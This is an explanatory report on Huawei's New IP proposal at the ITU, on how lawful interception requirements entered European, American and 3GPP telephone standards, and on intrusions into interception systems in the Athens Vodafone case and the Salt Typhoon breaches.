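In February 2020, before any newspaper had reported on the plan, RIPE NCC's *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020) asked TSAG not to pursue any of the work. RIPE NCC called the technical reasoning flawed and the alternative designs unproven. It objected most strongly to moving away from "bottom-up" decisions, in which the people who build and run networks agree on changes among themselves. It expected the market to take decades to adopt a new protocol, if it did so at all.

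The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*, sent on 30 March 2020, answered the proposal's claims one by one. C-83 stated that today's network was designed only for telephones and computers. The IETF replied that billions of other devices were already online and that one of its working groups on them was ten years old. C-83 treated links with satellite networks as a new problem, although the IETF had published a document on the subject in 1999. Some of the proposed services needed delays of less than a millisecond, which the speed of light rules out over long distances.

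The IETF also found a contradiction in the plan. The plan's separate address systems, with no common layer beneath them, would need complex "translators" between them. Huawei had warned of the same problem in networks with their own protocols, which it said would become islands.

Sharp objected mainly to the cost and duplication. Several bodies, including the IETF, the IEEE and the mobile partnership 3GPP, were already working on guaranteed delivery times. A protocol incompatible with the existing one would mean another migration lasting decades, while networks were still moving to IPv6. He also argued that a new standard would not remove the main obstacles to paid priority between networks, which are commercial. Thousands of independent operators would have to agree on prices, billing and responsibility for failures. European operators might have gained from charging for contracts, but ETNO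 also opposed the plan because it feared its members would have to replace equipment before recovering their investment.

In these three responses, RIPE NCC and the IETF mostly defended the existing process, and Sharp mostly defended the existing investment. None of them argued that New IP would make mass surveillance easier. Warnings about surveillance came mainly from the press, policy researchers and campaigners. The IETF also had its own position to protect. It reminded the ITU in its letter that it holds the copyright in the IP specifications and controls changes to them, and asked the ITU not to accept proposals to extend IETF protocols before the IETF had discussed them.

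### Huawei's reply and the Pennsylvania study

Huawei replied that critics had misunderstood the scope of New IP. In June 2020 Richard Li, chief scientist at its American research arm, wrote on a website set up for the purpose that New IP would complement the existing protocol and connect industrial networks that were not yet online. The Internet Society quotes Huawei's description of New IP as a "technology study initiative". Huawei also maintained that the network was already splitting into many different networks, and that New IP was meant to keep them connected.

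In July 2020 Huawei renamed the proposal Future Vertical Communication Networks in its ITU papers, "vertical" meaning specific to one industry, such as manufacturing or energy. Huawei now said the protocols were not meant to replace those of the internet. A narrower scope would have mattered in practice because a factory network has few private users to monitor. But the proposal kept nearly all its original features, and the study group that handled it still described the subject as "formerly named 'NewIP'". Mueller and Yoo think the change may have been a pragmatic retreat to the uses Huawei cared about most, or a matter of presentation.

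Their wider conclusion is that New IP was not necessarily a means of extending state control, and that economic motives explain it equally well. They give several reasons:

- China already controls its internet through licences for operators, state-run gateways to the outside world, liability for companies that carry banned content, and registration under real names. It did not need a new protocol to do so.
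- The ITU cannot impose a protocol on the world. Its procedures depend on consensus, and it has twice backed alternatives that lost to the internet's protocols: X.25 in the 1970s and the OSI suite, developed with ISO, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Chinese industrial policy had spent a decade promoting the functions that New IP emphasised, above all guaranteed delivery for factories, and Huawei stood to sell the equipment.
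- The security functions were not integral to New IP. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had developed a similar system for checking source addresses, and it was running on a Chinese IPv6 research network years before C-83.

The argument about motive is persuasive, but a function can be dangerous whatever its designer intended. China's existing controls depend on institutions that many other governments lack, such as licensed gateways and a reliable register of users. Those governments might gain far more than China from equipment that identifies senders by default.

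Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the argument from voluntary adoption also has a limit, because the market makes the choice only "absent a government mandate". The ITU's approval would have made such a mandate easier to justify. Sharp accepts that a government could mandate the technology, and objects only that this would not help networks in different countries work together.

The fourth point matters most for what came later, because if the sender checks can run on ordinary IPv6, New IP's failure did not rule them out.

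### How the ITU decided

The first big debate after the change of name took place at TSAG's online meeting in September 2020. Germany presented a paper from 23 European countries, the European Commission, the mobile operators' association GSMA and RIPE NCC. According to the ITU's *Report of the sixth TSAG meeting* (2020), they complained that only the name had changed and asked the ITU not to start work without a detailed study of what existing protocols could not do. The United States, Canada and Japan supported the paper.

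Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile asked that discussion continue on four new Questions, two in Study Group 11, which handles signalling and protocols, and two in Study Group 13, which handles future networks. Russia argued that new network architectures fell within the ITU's mandate and that nobody should block research on them. The report also records a fair question about whether the IETF's demands meant that the ITU needed other bodies' permission to begin new work. TSAG found no consensus and left the matter to the study groups.

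Both study groups met on 18 December 2020. Study Group 11's meeting had 116 delegates from 34 countries. The papers submitted were clearly divided (ITU, 2020). Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom and a Beijing university proposed wording for the Questions, and members from ten African countries, including Nigeria, Tanzania and Zambia, submitted a paper in support. On the other side, 22 European countries, the European Union and three industry bodies sent a joint paper, and the United States, Canada and Japan each sent their own.

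The ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting* (2020) reports that members reached no consensus on the wording of the two Questions, on creating them, on consulting governments about them, or on continuing to discuss them in that study period. The meeting also did not support the chair's suggestion to consult the IETF's working groups about a joint session. Study Group 13 turned down its own two Questions after what its report called a "significant number of objections". According to the Internet Society, the ITU would therefore stop discussing New IP until at least its assembly in March 2022.

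New IP failed after 15 months, while the face recognition draft survived for more than three years. One difference is that New IP threatened organisations that were already paying attention. RIPE NCC was an ITU member, the IETF had a formal channel to the ITU, and operators faced a large bill. These organisations could also object before any Question existed, when New IP's supporters still needed consensus to start work. People whose faces a camera might record had no comparable organisation representing them when China Telecom's proposal became a work item.

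### The ideas under later names

Within months, related ideas reappeared in smaller proposals. The Internet Society lists ITU proposals on "polymorphic networking" and on immersive real-time communications in March 2021, and on security for services with guaranteed delivery times in September 2021. Study Group 13 had also kept four texts from Network 2030, an ITU focus group on future networks that closed in July 2020, as possible starting points for new work items. The IETF had judged the focus group's results too unclear to justify new standards.

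A related draft Recommendation, Y.2086, was almost approved. It set out a "decentralized trustworthy network infrastructure", promoted mainly by Huawei, which would record ownership of internet names and addresses in a shared database open only to approved organisations. This would have displaced the arrangements now led by ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates them. The draft reached Last Call on the ITU's fast route in late 2021, and according to Mueller and Yoo it would have passed if British delegates had not raised substantive issues. Study Group 13 then had to reconsider it, and in 2023 Mueller and Yoo expected it to struggle.

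Huawei and the Chinese government turned to "IPv6+", a label for technologies compatible with IPv6, many of them already under development at the IETF. In 2021, Chinese agencies set the goal of making China a driving force in IPv6+ by 2025 and named ETSI and the IETF as places to pursue it. Huawei had secured an ETSI group on the subject in 2020, and more than 100 participants joined. The group asked for an extension in 2022, but ETSI refused after strong opposition, reportedly coordinated by the European Commission. Some critics regarded IPv6+ as New IP under another name. Mueller and Yoo disagree, because IPv6+ is not a new protocol and critics had told Huawei to take its ideas to the IETF. Chinese authors submitted more documents to the IETF in 2022 than in any earlier year.

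In May 2021, five months after the ITU's refusal, Huawei researchers published a paper with a security architecture almost identical to the one they had sent to Study Group 17. This version was built on IPv6.

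## How lawful interception is written into telephone network standards

Germany presented the European objections to Huawei's New IP plan at the ITU in September 2020. Four years later, two German police forces and a German security agency proposed text for a mobile network standard on lawful interception, and 3GPP approved the text within two months. Unlike New IP, interception is already required by national laws, so its supporters do not have to persuade 3GPP to include it.

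Telephone network standards began to include lawful interception in the mid-1990s, when digital exchanges and mobile phones were making it harder for police to tap a call by attaching equipment to a suspect's line.

### The European requirements of January 1995

On 17 January 1995 the Council of the European Union adopted a resolution on interception without holding a meeting. The copy that officials circulated in August, *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications* (1995), records that the Council used its written procedure. According to a commentary of the same title by the civil liberties group Statewatch, this procedure means that a text goes round the governments and passes unless someone raises substantial objections. Nobody consulted the European Parliament or the national parliaments, and the EU did not publish the resolution until November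 1996.

According to Statewatch, a critic of the policy, the FBI had developed the requirements in the resolution's annex, and the EU adopted them with a few small changes. A British minister's answer in Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, fits this account. The minister, Baroness Blatch, described the resolution as endorsing "international user requirements", the users being police and security agencies. FECL's *"Memorandum of Understanding" on the Interception of Telecommunications* (1996) reported that the EU states and Norway also signed a memorandum on the same subject in November 1995.

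Under the annex, operators should give the authorities a target's communications in real time, along with data such as the numbers dialled and the most accurate location the network has for a mobile phone. In urgent cases they should start intercepting within hours or minutes. An operator that encrypts traffic should hand it over unencrypted. Neither the target nor any other unauthorised person should notice the interception. Operators should also exclude traffic that the authorisation does not cover and design the system to prevent improper use.

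The resolution was not binding. Ministers called the annex "an important summary" of the authorities' needs and asked governments to take it into account. ETSI now states on its website that the resolution requires interception, but this is an overstatement because operators' duty to intercept comes from national law.

The resolution did, however, give standards bodies a text to work from. In September 1995 the Dutch delegation drafted a letter, the Council of the European Union's *Draft letter to international telecommunications standardization bodies* (1995), to send them the resolution and ask them to take note of it. ETSI went further and in 1996 produced a technical report, ETR 331, intended as a way to incorporate the resolution into its standards. The report's successor, ETSI's *Requirements of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2017), is a technical specification written from the police point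 of view. It lists the resolution, a non-binding text that no parliament had debated, as a normative reference, meaning a document necessary for applying the specification.

### CALEA and the American safe harbour

In October 1994, the United States passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone carriers to make their equipment capable of interception within four years. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications quickly and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications" when it has a court order or other lawful authorisation.

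The law also bars police from demanding a specific design or stopping a carrier from adopting new equipment, and the duties it imposes do not extend to "information services", according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

CALEA links the duty to standards through a safe harbour. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier complies with the law if it follows publicly available technical requirements that an industry association or standards body has adopted to meet the law's requirements. J-STD-025 is one such standard listed in the rules of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator (FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2021)). Carriers can build something else if they show that it meets the law, and the duty applies even if no standard exists. Few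 carriers would turn down the certainty of the safe harbour, so in practice the details of interception depend heavily on whoever writes the standard.

Congress foresaw that the industry might write a poor standard, so it allowed a government agency "or any other person" to petition the FCC to set its own requirements. These must be cost-effective and must protect communications the government is not authorised to intercept. In 1998, as the compliance deadline approached, the industry and the government disagreed over the interim standard. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) asked the FCC to suspend enforcement, allow at least 24 months for any changes and return further technical work to the TIA subcommittee that had written the standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that AT&T Wireless, Lucent and Ericsson asked for a delay until October 2000 because compliant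 equipment would not be ready.

In 2006, when carriers were working out how to intercept broadband and internet telephony, the FCC decided in its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* that it would be premature to intervene in standard-setting unless someone filed a petition. Industry bodies were already writing the standards with police agencies.

Privacy groups can formally challenge an American interception standard by petition, but an outsider who objects to a clause in a 3GPP specification has to become a member and persuade the committee.

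### Who writes the specifications

Two committees do most of the standards work on lawful interception outside the United States. ETSI's Technical Committee on Lawful Interception (TC LI) brings together governments, police agencies, operators and equipment makers. It concentrates on the "handover", the format and connection through which an operator delivers intercepted material to the authorities, and also writes the interface for sending warrants to operators. ETSI's *TC LI* describes the committee's standards as exclusively technical and lists support for the 1995 resolution first among its activities. The committee's work now extends well beyond phones, and in 2024 it published a specification for requesting data about vehicles.

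SA3-LI, a subgroup of 3GPP's security group, specifies how interception works inside mobile networks. As early as March 2002, it received a paper on CALEA, the American interception law, from TR45, a TIA committee. The paper, *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), quotes the three aims that Congress had tried to balance: giving police a narrow interception capability, protecting privacy, and leaving room for new technology.

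SA3-LI now maintains three main specifications:

- TS 33.126 contains the requirements, meaning what an operator must be able to do.
- TS 33.127 describes the architecture, meaning which parts of the network do it.
- TS 33.128 defines the protocols, both inside the network and for the handover to police (3GPP's *Protocol and procedures for Lawful Interception (LI)*).

National officials take part in both committees and write text for them. According to a 2007 meeting record, 3GPP's *TSG-SA3 LI Meeting#25*, "UK HO" (presumably the British Home Office) was to draft the scope of an ETSI specification for delivering 3GPP intercepts. SA3-LI would agree the scope by email, and one of its participants would take it to TC LI. The purpose was to guide national regulation. In the 1995 letter, by contrast, ministries asked engineers to take note of their needs.

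In *The standardisation of lawful interception technologies in the 3GPP* (2022), Becker, ten Oever and Nanni analysed SA3-LI's documents and concluded that European and North American governments and their consultants set the lawful interception standards that equipment makers everywhere implement. The journal article that followed, *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition* (2024), adds that the Chinese government does not take part in this work at 3GPP.

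### What a "clean-up" can change

The German and Swiss proposal of October 2024 is a good example of the routine work. 3GPP's *TS 33.126 cleanup and supplementation* (2024) lists the proposal's sources as the criminal police of Lower Saxony (LKA Niedersachsen); the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA); ZITiS, which develops technical tools for German security authorities; and Ofcom, the Swiss communications regulator. They classed it as a correction that would remove redundancies and ambiguities, and most of it fits that description, including many changes to capital letters.

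A few changes affect the substance. One clause covers digits that a target types after a call connects, such as a menu choice or a bank PIN. The change request shows wording that requires operators to report these digits "on a per-warrant basis" and lets them switch the function on or off "per warrant". The published text keeps the reporting duty and the switch but omits both phrases, so an operator could now arguably comply with one switch for its whole system. The practical effect may be small, because another clause still limits interception to the services that the warrant specifies.

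The other change takes the opposite form but also widens the text. Several secrecy clauses had applied "before, during, and after" an interception. The published version instead has one general clause to that effect, which also covers the clauses on secrecy from other operators, third parties and other countries, where the phrase had not appeared.

Neither change looks like an attempt to hide anything, but few people outside the committee would look for a change to the scope of interception in a document with "cleanup" in its title.

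### One warrant, step by step

The current requirements are in version 19.3.0 of TS 33.126, which ETSI published in January 2026 (ETSI's *Lawful Interception requirements* (2026)). Suppose that a judge authorises police to intercept the calls and mobile data of one phone number for 30 days. TS 33.126 and the overview by Rizzo (2022), in *Lawful Interception in mobile networks*, show how the warrant would pass through the network:

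1. The police serve the warrant on the operator, although in some countries a court does so. It specifies the target, the services and the period.
2. The operator's administration function loads these details into the network. The network matches the phone number to the permanent identifier of the subscription and to the temporary identifiers that it assigns to the phone.
3. Points of interception, which are functions inside the equipment that handles calls and data, look for those identifiers. When the target uses the phone, they copy the content and record related information, such as the other party, the time, the location and any failed attempts. If one part of the network detects the target's session and another carries the content, a triggering function in the first tells the second to start copying.
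4. The mediation and delivery function converts the copies into the agreed format and sends them to the police. One half of it handles the related information and the other half handles content.
5. The police monitoring facility receives both streams, with timestamps and references that allow officers to match a conversation to its data.
6. After 30 days, or earlier if the police end the interception, the operator removes the target's details from the network.

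3GPP's *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* (TS 33.127, 2025) covers interception in many parts of the network, including the subscriber database, text messaging, location services, push-to-talk and the function that calculates charges.

American law requires a step that TS 33.126 does not. Under CALEA, an interception on a carrier's premises can start only with the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's staff. An operator that follows TS 33.126 can automate the whole path from the police interface to the point of interception, if national law allows it. Automation would speed up urgent cases, but it would also remove an employee who could notice a problem with an order.

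An interception system holds a list of everyone under surveillance, which 3GPP's *LI security and deployment considerations* treats as the system's most sensitive information. An operator can store the full list at every point of interception or keep it in one central function. Storing it at every point presumably makes the system less likely to miss a call, but gives an intruder more places to find the list. 3GPP does not standardise the measures that protect the list from unauthorised access. As of January 2026, SA3-LI was still drafting a specification for testing the security of interception systems (3GPP (2026)). Intruders abused such systems at a Greek operator in 2004 and 2005, and reached those of American operators two decades later.

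### How the requirements have grown since 1995

The 1995 annex and the 2026 specification have much the same structure. The differences are mostly in reach and detail.

| Subject | 1995 resolution | TS 33.126 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Operators hand over traffic free of any encryption they initiated | The same, or they supply the keys; also covers customers who are roaming |
| Secrecy | The target and other unauthorised people must not notice | Also covers other police agencies, other operators, other countries and automated systems |
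| Location | Most accurate location known to the network | Also periodic or on demand, even when the phone is idle |
| Excluding others | Only traffic within the authorisation | The same, plus the ability to redact |
| Records | National rules may require a protected record | Operators must make unnoticed changes to their logs impossible |

The requirements in TS 33.126 bind an operator only where national law applies them. But an equipment maker that sells to operators in many countries will probably find it simplest to support most of the requirements.

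### Encryption, and the keys of people who are not targets

Before delivering intercepted material to police, an operator must either remove any encryption it provides or manages, or give them what they need to decrypt the material. If it supplies the target with keys but does not run the encrypted service, it must hand over the keys. It must also keep enough key material during a communication to let police start intercepting partway through, and delete this material when it is no longer needed for interception. These rules do not cover encryption that users add themselves, for instance with a messaging app whose keys the operator never holds.

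A roaming clause that 3GPP added in June 2019 goes furthest. When a customer travels, the home operator must give the visited network the means to decrypt services that are encrypted between the phone and a point outside the visited network, if the keys originate with the home operator. The duty applies "independently of whether or not the subscriber is an LI Target" in the visited network. A Spanish operator, for example, must share decryption material for its customers in Germany, including the great majority whom no German authority is investigating.

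The home operator sends everyone's keys because another clause of TS 33.126 prohibits letting it learn whom the visited country is watching. If the German operator asked for the keys of one Spanish customer, the Spanish operator would learn that Germany was watching that person. Sending everyone's keys removes the need to ask, but it also shares the keys of people who are not under investigation.

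3GPP still has no complete mechanism for intercepting encrypted services. *Lawful Interception Handling of Protected Services*, a 3GPP study that ETSI published in July 2026, looks for one. According to the study, the main approach so far has been to leave encryption off wherever it might conflict with interception. This exposes traffic to third parties and usually also disables the check that nobody has altered the data.

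The study covers services whose encryption depends on keys that the operator can derive from the credentials in the SIM card. For these it proposes that:

- the home operator sends the visited operator a key every time it creates or updates one for a roaming customer;
- the visited network inspects traffic for the start of such encrypted sessions, when the phone and the service exchange the settings for their encryption (the "handshake");
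- phones and services avoid ordinary forward secrecy, a technique that adds a temporary key known only to the two ends, or use a version based on the operator's keys;
- the interception system stores information from handshakes before any warrant exists, so that police can join a session halfway through.

The last item, which is optional, is the most complex because the visited network must track every session that might later interest the police. The third item needs changes to phones, because 3GPP's current security profiles neither require nor support the settings it depends on. A phone modified to avoid interception would defeat the design, since the study assumes unmodified equipment.

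The study addresses privacy in less than a page. It finds minimal effect when customers are on their home network, because the home operator already has the keys. It accepts that sending keys abroad "arguably" gives attackers more opportunities, but concludes that customers would still probably be safer than they are now, when operators leave encryption off. That comparison is fair, but it assumes that the visited network must be able to intercept on its own, which a privacy advocate would question.

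Two of the study's choices would limit the harm. Its preferred option is for the operator to decrypt the traffic, so that police receive the plain content and the keys stay inside the operator's systems. It also suggests, as an optional measure, separating the keys for reading traffic from the keys for authenticating it. Without this separation, a faulty or compromised interception system could produce traffic that seemed to come from the target, which would be serious if the material reached a court.

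### Undetectable, including to AI

TS 33.126 lists many parties who must not be able to detect an interception, including the target, other users, unauthorised staff, other police agencies, other operators and people in other countries. A failure in the interception system must not affect the service of the target or anyone else.

Since June 2019 the list has also included software, so unauthorised "processes (including automated or Artificial Intelligence based systems)" that form part of the service must not be able to detect an interception. A companion clause requires the design of interception to be "compatible and transparent" with automated network management, including AI. In engineering, "transparent" usually means that other systems can work without detecting the function.

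Operators use such software to find faults, move traffic and spot unusual behaviour. A tap creates extra copies of traffic and extra instructions to equipment, which a good monitoring system might well flag or even try to correct. The clauses presumably aim to prevent both. But a monitoring system that cannot detect lawful taps probably cannot detect an unlawful one set up through the same interception functions. The clause allows an operator to authorise a particular system to detect interceptions, which would solve this problem but give one more system access to the targets' identities.

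TS 33.127 also provides for intercepting information related to a target at the network data analytics function (NWDAF), an AI-related function that produces statistics and predictions from a 5G network's own data.

### The clauses that limit interception

The limits in TS 33.126 have the same mandatory wording as its other requirements. Every interception belongs to exactly one warrant. The operator must ensure that it intercepts only communications of the target's equipment, facilities or services, or communications associated with them. It may intercept only the services the warrant specifies, and only for the specified period. It must be able to redact information the warrant does not authorise, without altering the rest. The scope clause describes a system that works from specific target identifiers, so the document does not provide for collecting everyone's communications and searching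 them later.

The operator must also keep records of how it handles interceptions and protect those records with a mechanism such as cryptographic hashing. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An employee who deleted a line from the log to hide an illegal tap would leave evidence, but only if the system had logged the tap.

How much these clauses protect people depends on matters outside the specification. The specification defines a "warrant" as the formal mechanism by which an agency requires interception, and lists an "intercept request" alongside a judicial order. A country where a police officer can order a tap without a judge can therefore use the system unchanged. One warrant can also cover many people, because operators must be able to intercept by the identifier of a group, such as the participants in a conference call. Only authorised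 staff may see the logs. The specification recommends auditing in a non-binding annex and leaves its form to each jurisdiction.

So the limits work best against mistakes and individual misuse within the operator. They do very little against a government that issues improper orders, and it is hard to see how a technical specification could do more, short of leaving the capability out.

### The police case and the privacy case

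Police agencies argue that they are trying to keep an old power rather than gain a new one. Europol, the EU's police agency, made this argument about 5G in a 2019 position paper. A 5G phone can conceal its permanent identifier when it connects by radio, which defeats the portable devices that police use to identify nearby phones. Europol also worried about networks split between several companies or countries, and about traffic that never passes through the network's core. TS 33.126 addresses much of this by requiring operators to translate a temporary identifier into the permanent one in near real time, and to be able to intercept at the edge of the network as well as in the core.

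Europol's July 2024 paper describes how roaming can prevent interception. Under "home routing", a traveller's calls go back through the home operator. If the phone and the home operator also encrypt them, the visited network cannot read them. Local police then cannot intercept a suspect who uses a foreign SIM card, even a resident who bought one to avoid interception, unless the foreign operator cooperates. An EU country can send another a European Investigation Order, but the reply can take up to 120 days, which is too slow for a kidnapping. Europol suggested either an EU law requiring operators to switch off this extra encryption for roaming customers, or a new procedure allowing police to send interception requests directly and quickly to operators in other member states. It noted that under the second, one country would learn whom another was investigating.

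The 3GPP study offers a third remedy, in which the encryption stays on and the visited operator receives the keys. For an ordinary traveller this is better than no encryption, because a thief who taps the radio link or a cable cannot read the traffic. It is worse than the fast cross-border request, under which nobody opens any communications except a target's. With the cross-border request, police would lose some secrecy and speed, and the home country's authorities could refuse. The choice depends on whether police in one country should have to trust those in another, which is an odd question for a committee that writes encryption profiles to settle.

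The privacy objections go beyond roaming. Any network that installs an interception system can secretly copy any subscriber's calls, whatever the quality of the local courts, and ETSI reports that its specifications are used in many countries. The system is also a target for intruders. Becker and colleagues also object to how the standards are written, and call for more participation by civil society to give the standards more democratic legitimacy.

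Police and operators can reasonably argue that national law would require interception even without a standard, and that each operator would then build its own system, perhaps without logs, redaction or limits to one target. A common specification makes lawful interception cheaper and probably safer. But it also gives governments a low-cost interception system they would have struggled to design, and its limits are easier to ignore than its capability. The IETF considered similar arguments about internet protocols and refused to include wiretapping in them.

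### The EU's lawful access plans

The European Commission now wants to make standards part of its policy on police access to data. In 2024 a group of experts from EU institutions and member states recommended "lawful access by design", meaning that engineers should plan for police access while they develop a technology. The group also recommended better police representation in standards bodies. The Commission then published a roadmap in June 2025 covering data retention, interception, forensics, decryption, standardisation and the use of AI by police. It planned to work with Europol, industry and police practitioners on a common approach to standards for internal security, and to look at measures for cross-border interception by 2027. It also scheduled a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to assess ways of giving police lawful access to encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity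 and fundamental rights.

TC LI already works on standards for one such EU law, the e-Evidence Regulation. Since August 2026, the regulation has allowed an authority in one member state to order a service provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence. The committee has defined the interface through which authorities and providers exchange these orders (ETSI). The regulation covers stored data, not live interception, and applies to many online services as well as telephone operators.

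The plans on encryption would be a much larger step. Since 1995 the requirements have covered only encryption that the operator provides, which leaves out messaging services with end-to-end encryption. A standard that gave police access to messages on these services would have to change how the services create or store keys for all users, since nobody can know in advance which users a warrant will name.

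## When interception systems are used by intruders

An interception system copies calls without the customer noticing, whether or not the person controlling it has a warrant. Intruders have exploited this on a national scale at least once, in Greece in 2004 and 2005. Two decades later, a group linked to China copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American carriers.

### The Vodafone taps in Athens

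In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the Greek case from hundreds of pages of depositions to a parliamentary committee. Vodafone Greece used Ericsson's AXE exchanges, the computers that connect calls. A subsystem inside the exchange copies a tapped phone's calls to a police line, and the operator's staff enter the warrants in a separate management program. Both hold a list of taps, so an auditor can compare the lists, and a tap that appears only in the exchange is probably illegal.

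Vodafone had only the copying subsystem, which Ericsson included in an upgrade that Vodafone installed in early 2003. It had not bought the management program. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that activating the feature properly would have cost an operator millions of dollars in extra hardware, software and passwords. Vodafone's exchanges therefore contained code that could tap any subscriber, but no list of warrants to check the taps against. According to *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024), the interface met ETSI's specifications, which followed the American requirements.

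In June 2004 someone opened accounts for the first of fourteen mobile phones that would receive the copied calls. Between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. Engineers can patch an AXE exchange while it is running, because a restart would cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code. When a target made or received a call, their software started the copying subsystem directly and sent the duplicate to one of the fourteen "shadow" phones. Encryption on the radio link did not protect the calls, since they cross the operator's core network unencrypted.

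The intruders hid the taps in several ways:

- They kept the tapped numbers in a separate area of memory instead of the exchange's official register.
- They altered the command that lists active blocks, so that the interception blocks did not appear.
- They probably also altered the command that prints checksums, the codes technicians use to confirm that nobody has changed the software. Prevelakis and Spinellis inferred this from the failure of routine checks to find anything.
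- They made the exchange respond to a secret signal. An ordinary command followed by six spaces switched off the transaction log and its alarm, and let the intruders give interception commands.

The intrusion was discovered after an update to the intruders' software on 24 January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed a minor fault. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchanges' regular backups of their programs and data. They found the tapped numbers, then the rogue code, which they reconstructed as about 6,500 lines. Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone isolated the code three days later, and its chief executive ordered the code removed the next day.

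The intruders had tapped about a hundred phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Investigators worked out how the taps operated, when they ran, and who had called whom. By 2007 they had not established who was responsible, or whether anyone had recorded the calls. Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died on 9 March 2005, apparently by suicide, but nobody has shown that he was involved.

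Much of the evidence was lost. The exchanges kept transaction logs for only five days, because the space was needed for billing data. In July 2005 Vodafone wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books at one exchange. Prevelakis and Spinellis also criticise Vodafone for removing the code so quickly, which they think warned the intruders before police could locate the shadow phones. But in their own timeline, those phones made no calls after 4 March, three days before Vodafone touched the software. That could be chance, or someone who knew of Ericsson's findings may have warned the intruders. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

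### What Salt Typhoon reached

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had entered the networks of several American broadband providers. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. The hackers might have had access for months to systems that carriers use to answer court-authorised wiretap requests.

On 13 November, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in a joint statement. They said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the intruders had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" made under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated all three findings the following April.

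Many accounts overstate the last finding. The information could have been a list of targets, or records that a carrier had gathered to answer an order. The officials did not confirm that the intruders used the interception system to start any taps, as the intruders in Athens did. Landau argues that losing the requests alone would be severe, because China could learn from them which of its agents the United States had and had not discovered.

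The reported number of victims grew over time and depends on what is counted. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports at least nine American telecommunications companies as victims over a two-year period. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had affected 200 or more American organisations and 80 countries. At about the same time, agencies from the United States, its closest intelligence allies, Japan and several European countries issued joint technical advice. They described intruders who concentrated on large carriers' routers, then used the compromised equipment and trusted connections to enter other networks, including government and hotel networks.

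According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the group got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need previously undisclosed ones. The damage varied between carriers. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that T-Mobile's staff spent months looking for suspicious activity, found the intruders early and largely avoided a wide breach. The company's security chief and three colleagues ended the intrusion by cutting the cable of a compromised machine at a data centre in Washington state.

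Some of Salt Typhoon's infrastructure may have been closer to the United States than American officials assumed. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation of three Chinese state-owned carriers that had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal restrictions. One of their networks appeared on routes to the group's servers, though traffic can cross a network without its owner's help.

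### The American regulator's ruling and its reversal

Section 105 of CALEA, the American interception law, requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" can start only with lawful authorisation. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that this clause obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. According to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), the duty covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment they choose.

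The ruling took effect at once. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet their duty without basic measures such as replacing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and that leaving a known flaw unpatched would appear to breach it. The measures had to cover the whole company, since an attacker can enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there to the interception system. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required many kinds of communications providers to write and maintain cybersecurity plans.

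Three industry associations asked the FCC in February to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November 2025 it did so by two votes to one, according to USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), and dropped the proposed rules as well. The majority gave several reasons:

- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted, so it could not create a duty just by interpreting the law.
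- Section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, and the ruling had extended it to the entire network.
- "Interception" means acquiring communications while they are in transit, so the clause does not protect stored data.
- The ruling imposed the same vague standard on every carrier without indicating which weaknesses to fix first.

The majority preferred voluntary cooperation. Carriers had already agreed to patch faster, review access controls and share more information about threats.

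Gomez (2025), the dissenting commissioner, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that section 105 does impose a security duty and that voluntary cooperation had not prevented Salt Typhoon. She had proposed refining the requirements through a bipartisan rulemaking, but the majority declined.

The majority's textual argument is reasonable, because the statute does refer to switching premises. But under its reading, the security clause would not cover most of what Salt Typhoon is known to have taken, since call logs and copied request data are largely stored information. The order also describes rulemaking with public comment as the proper way to implement CALEA, but withdraws the proposal that would have started that process.

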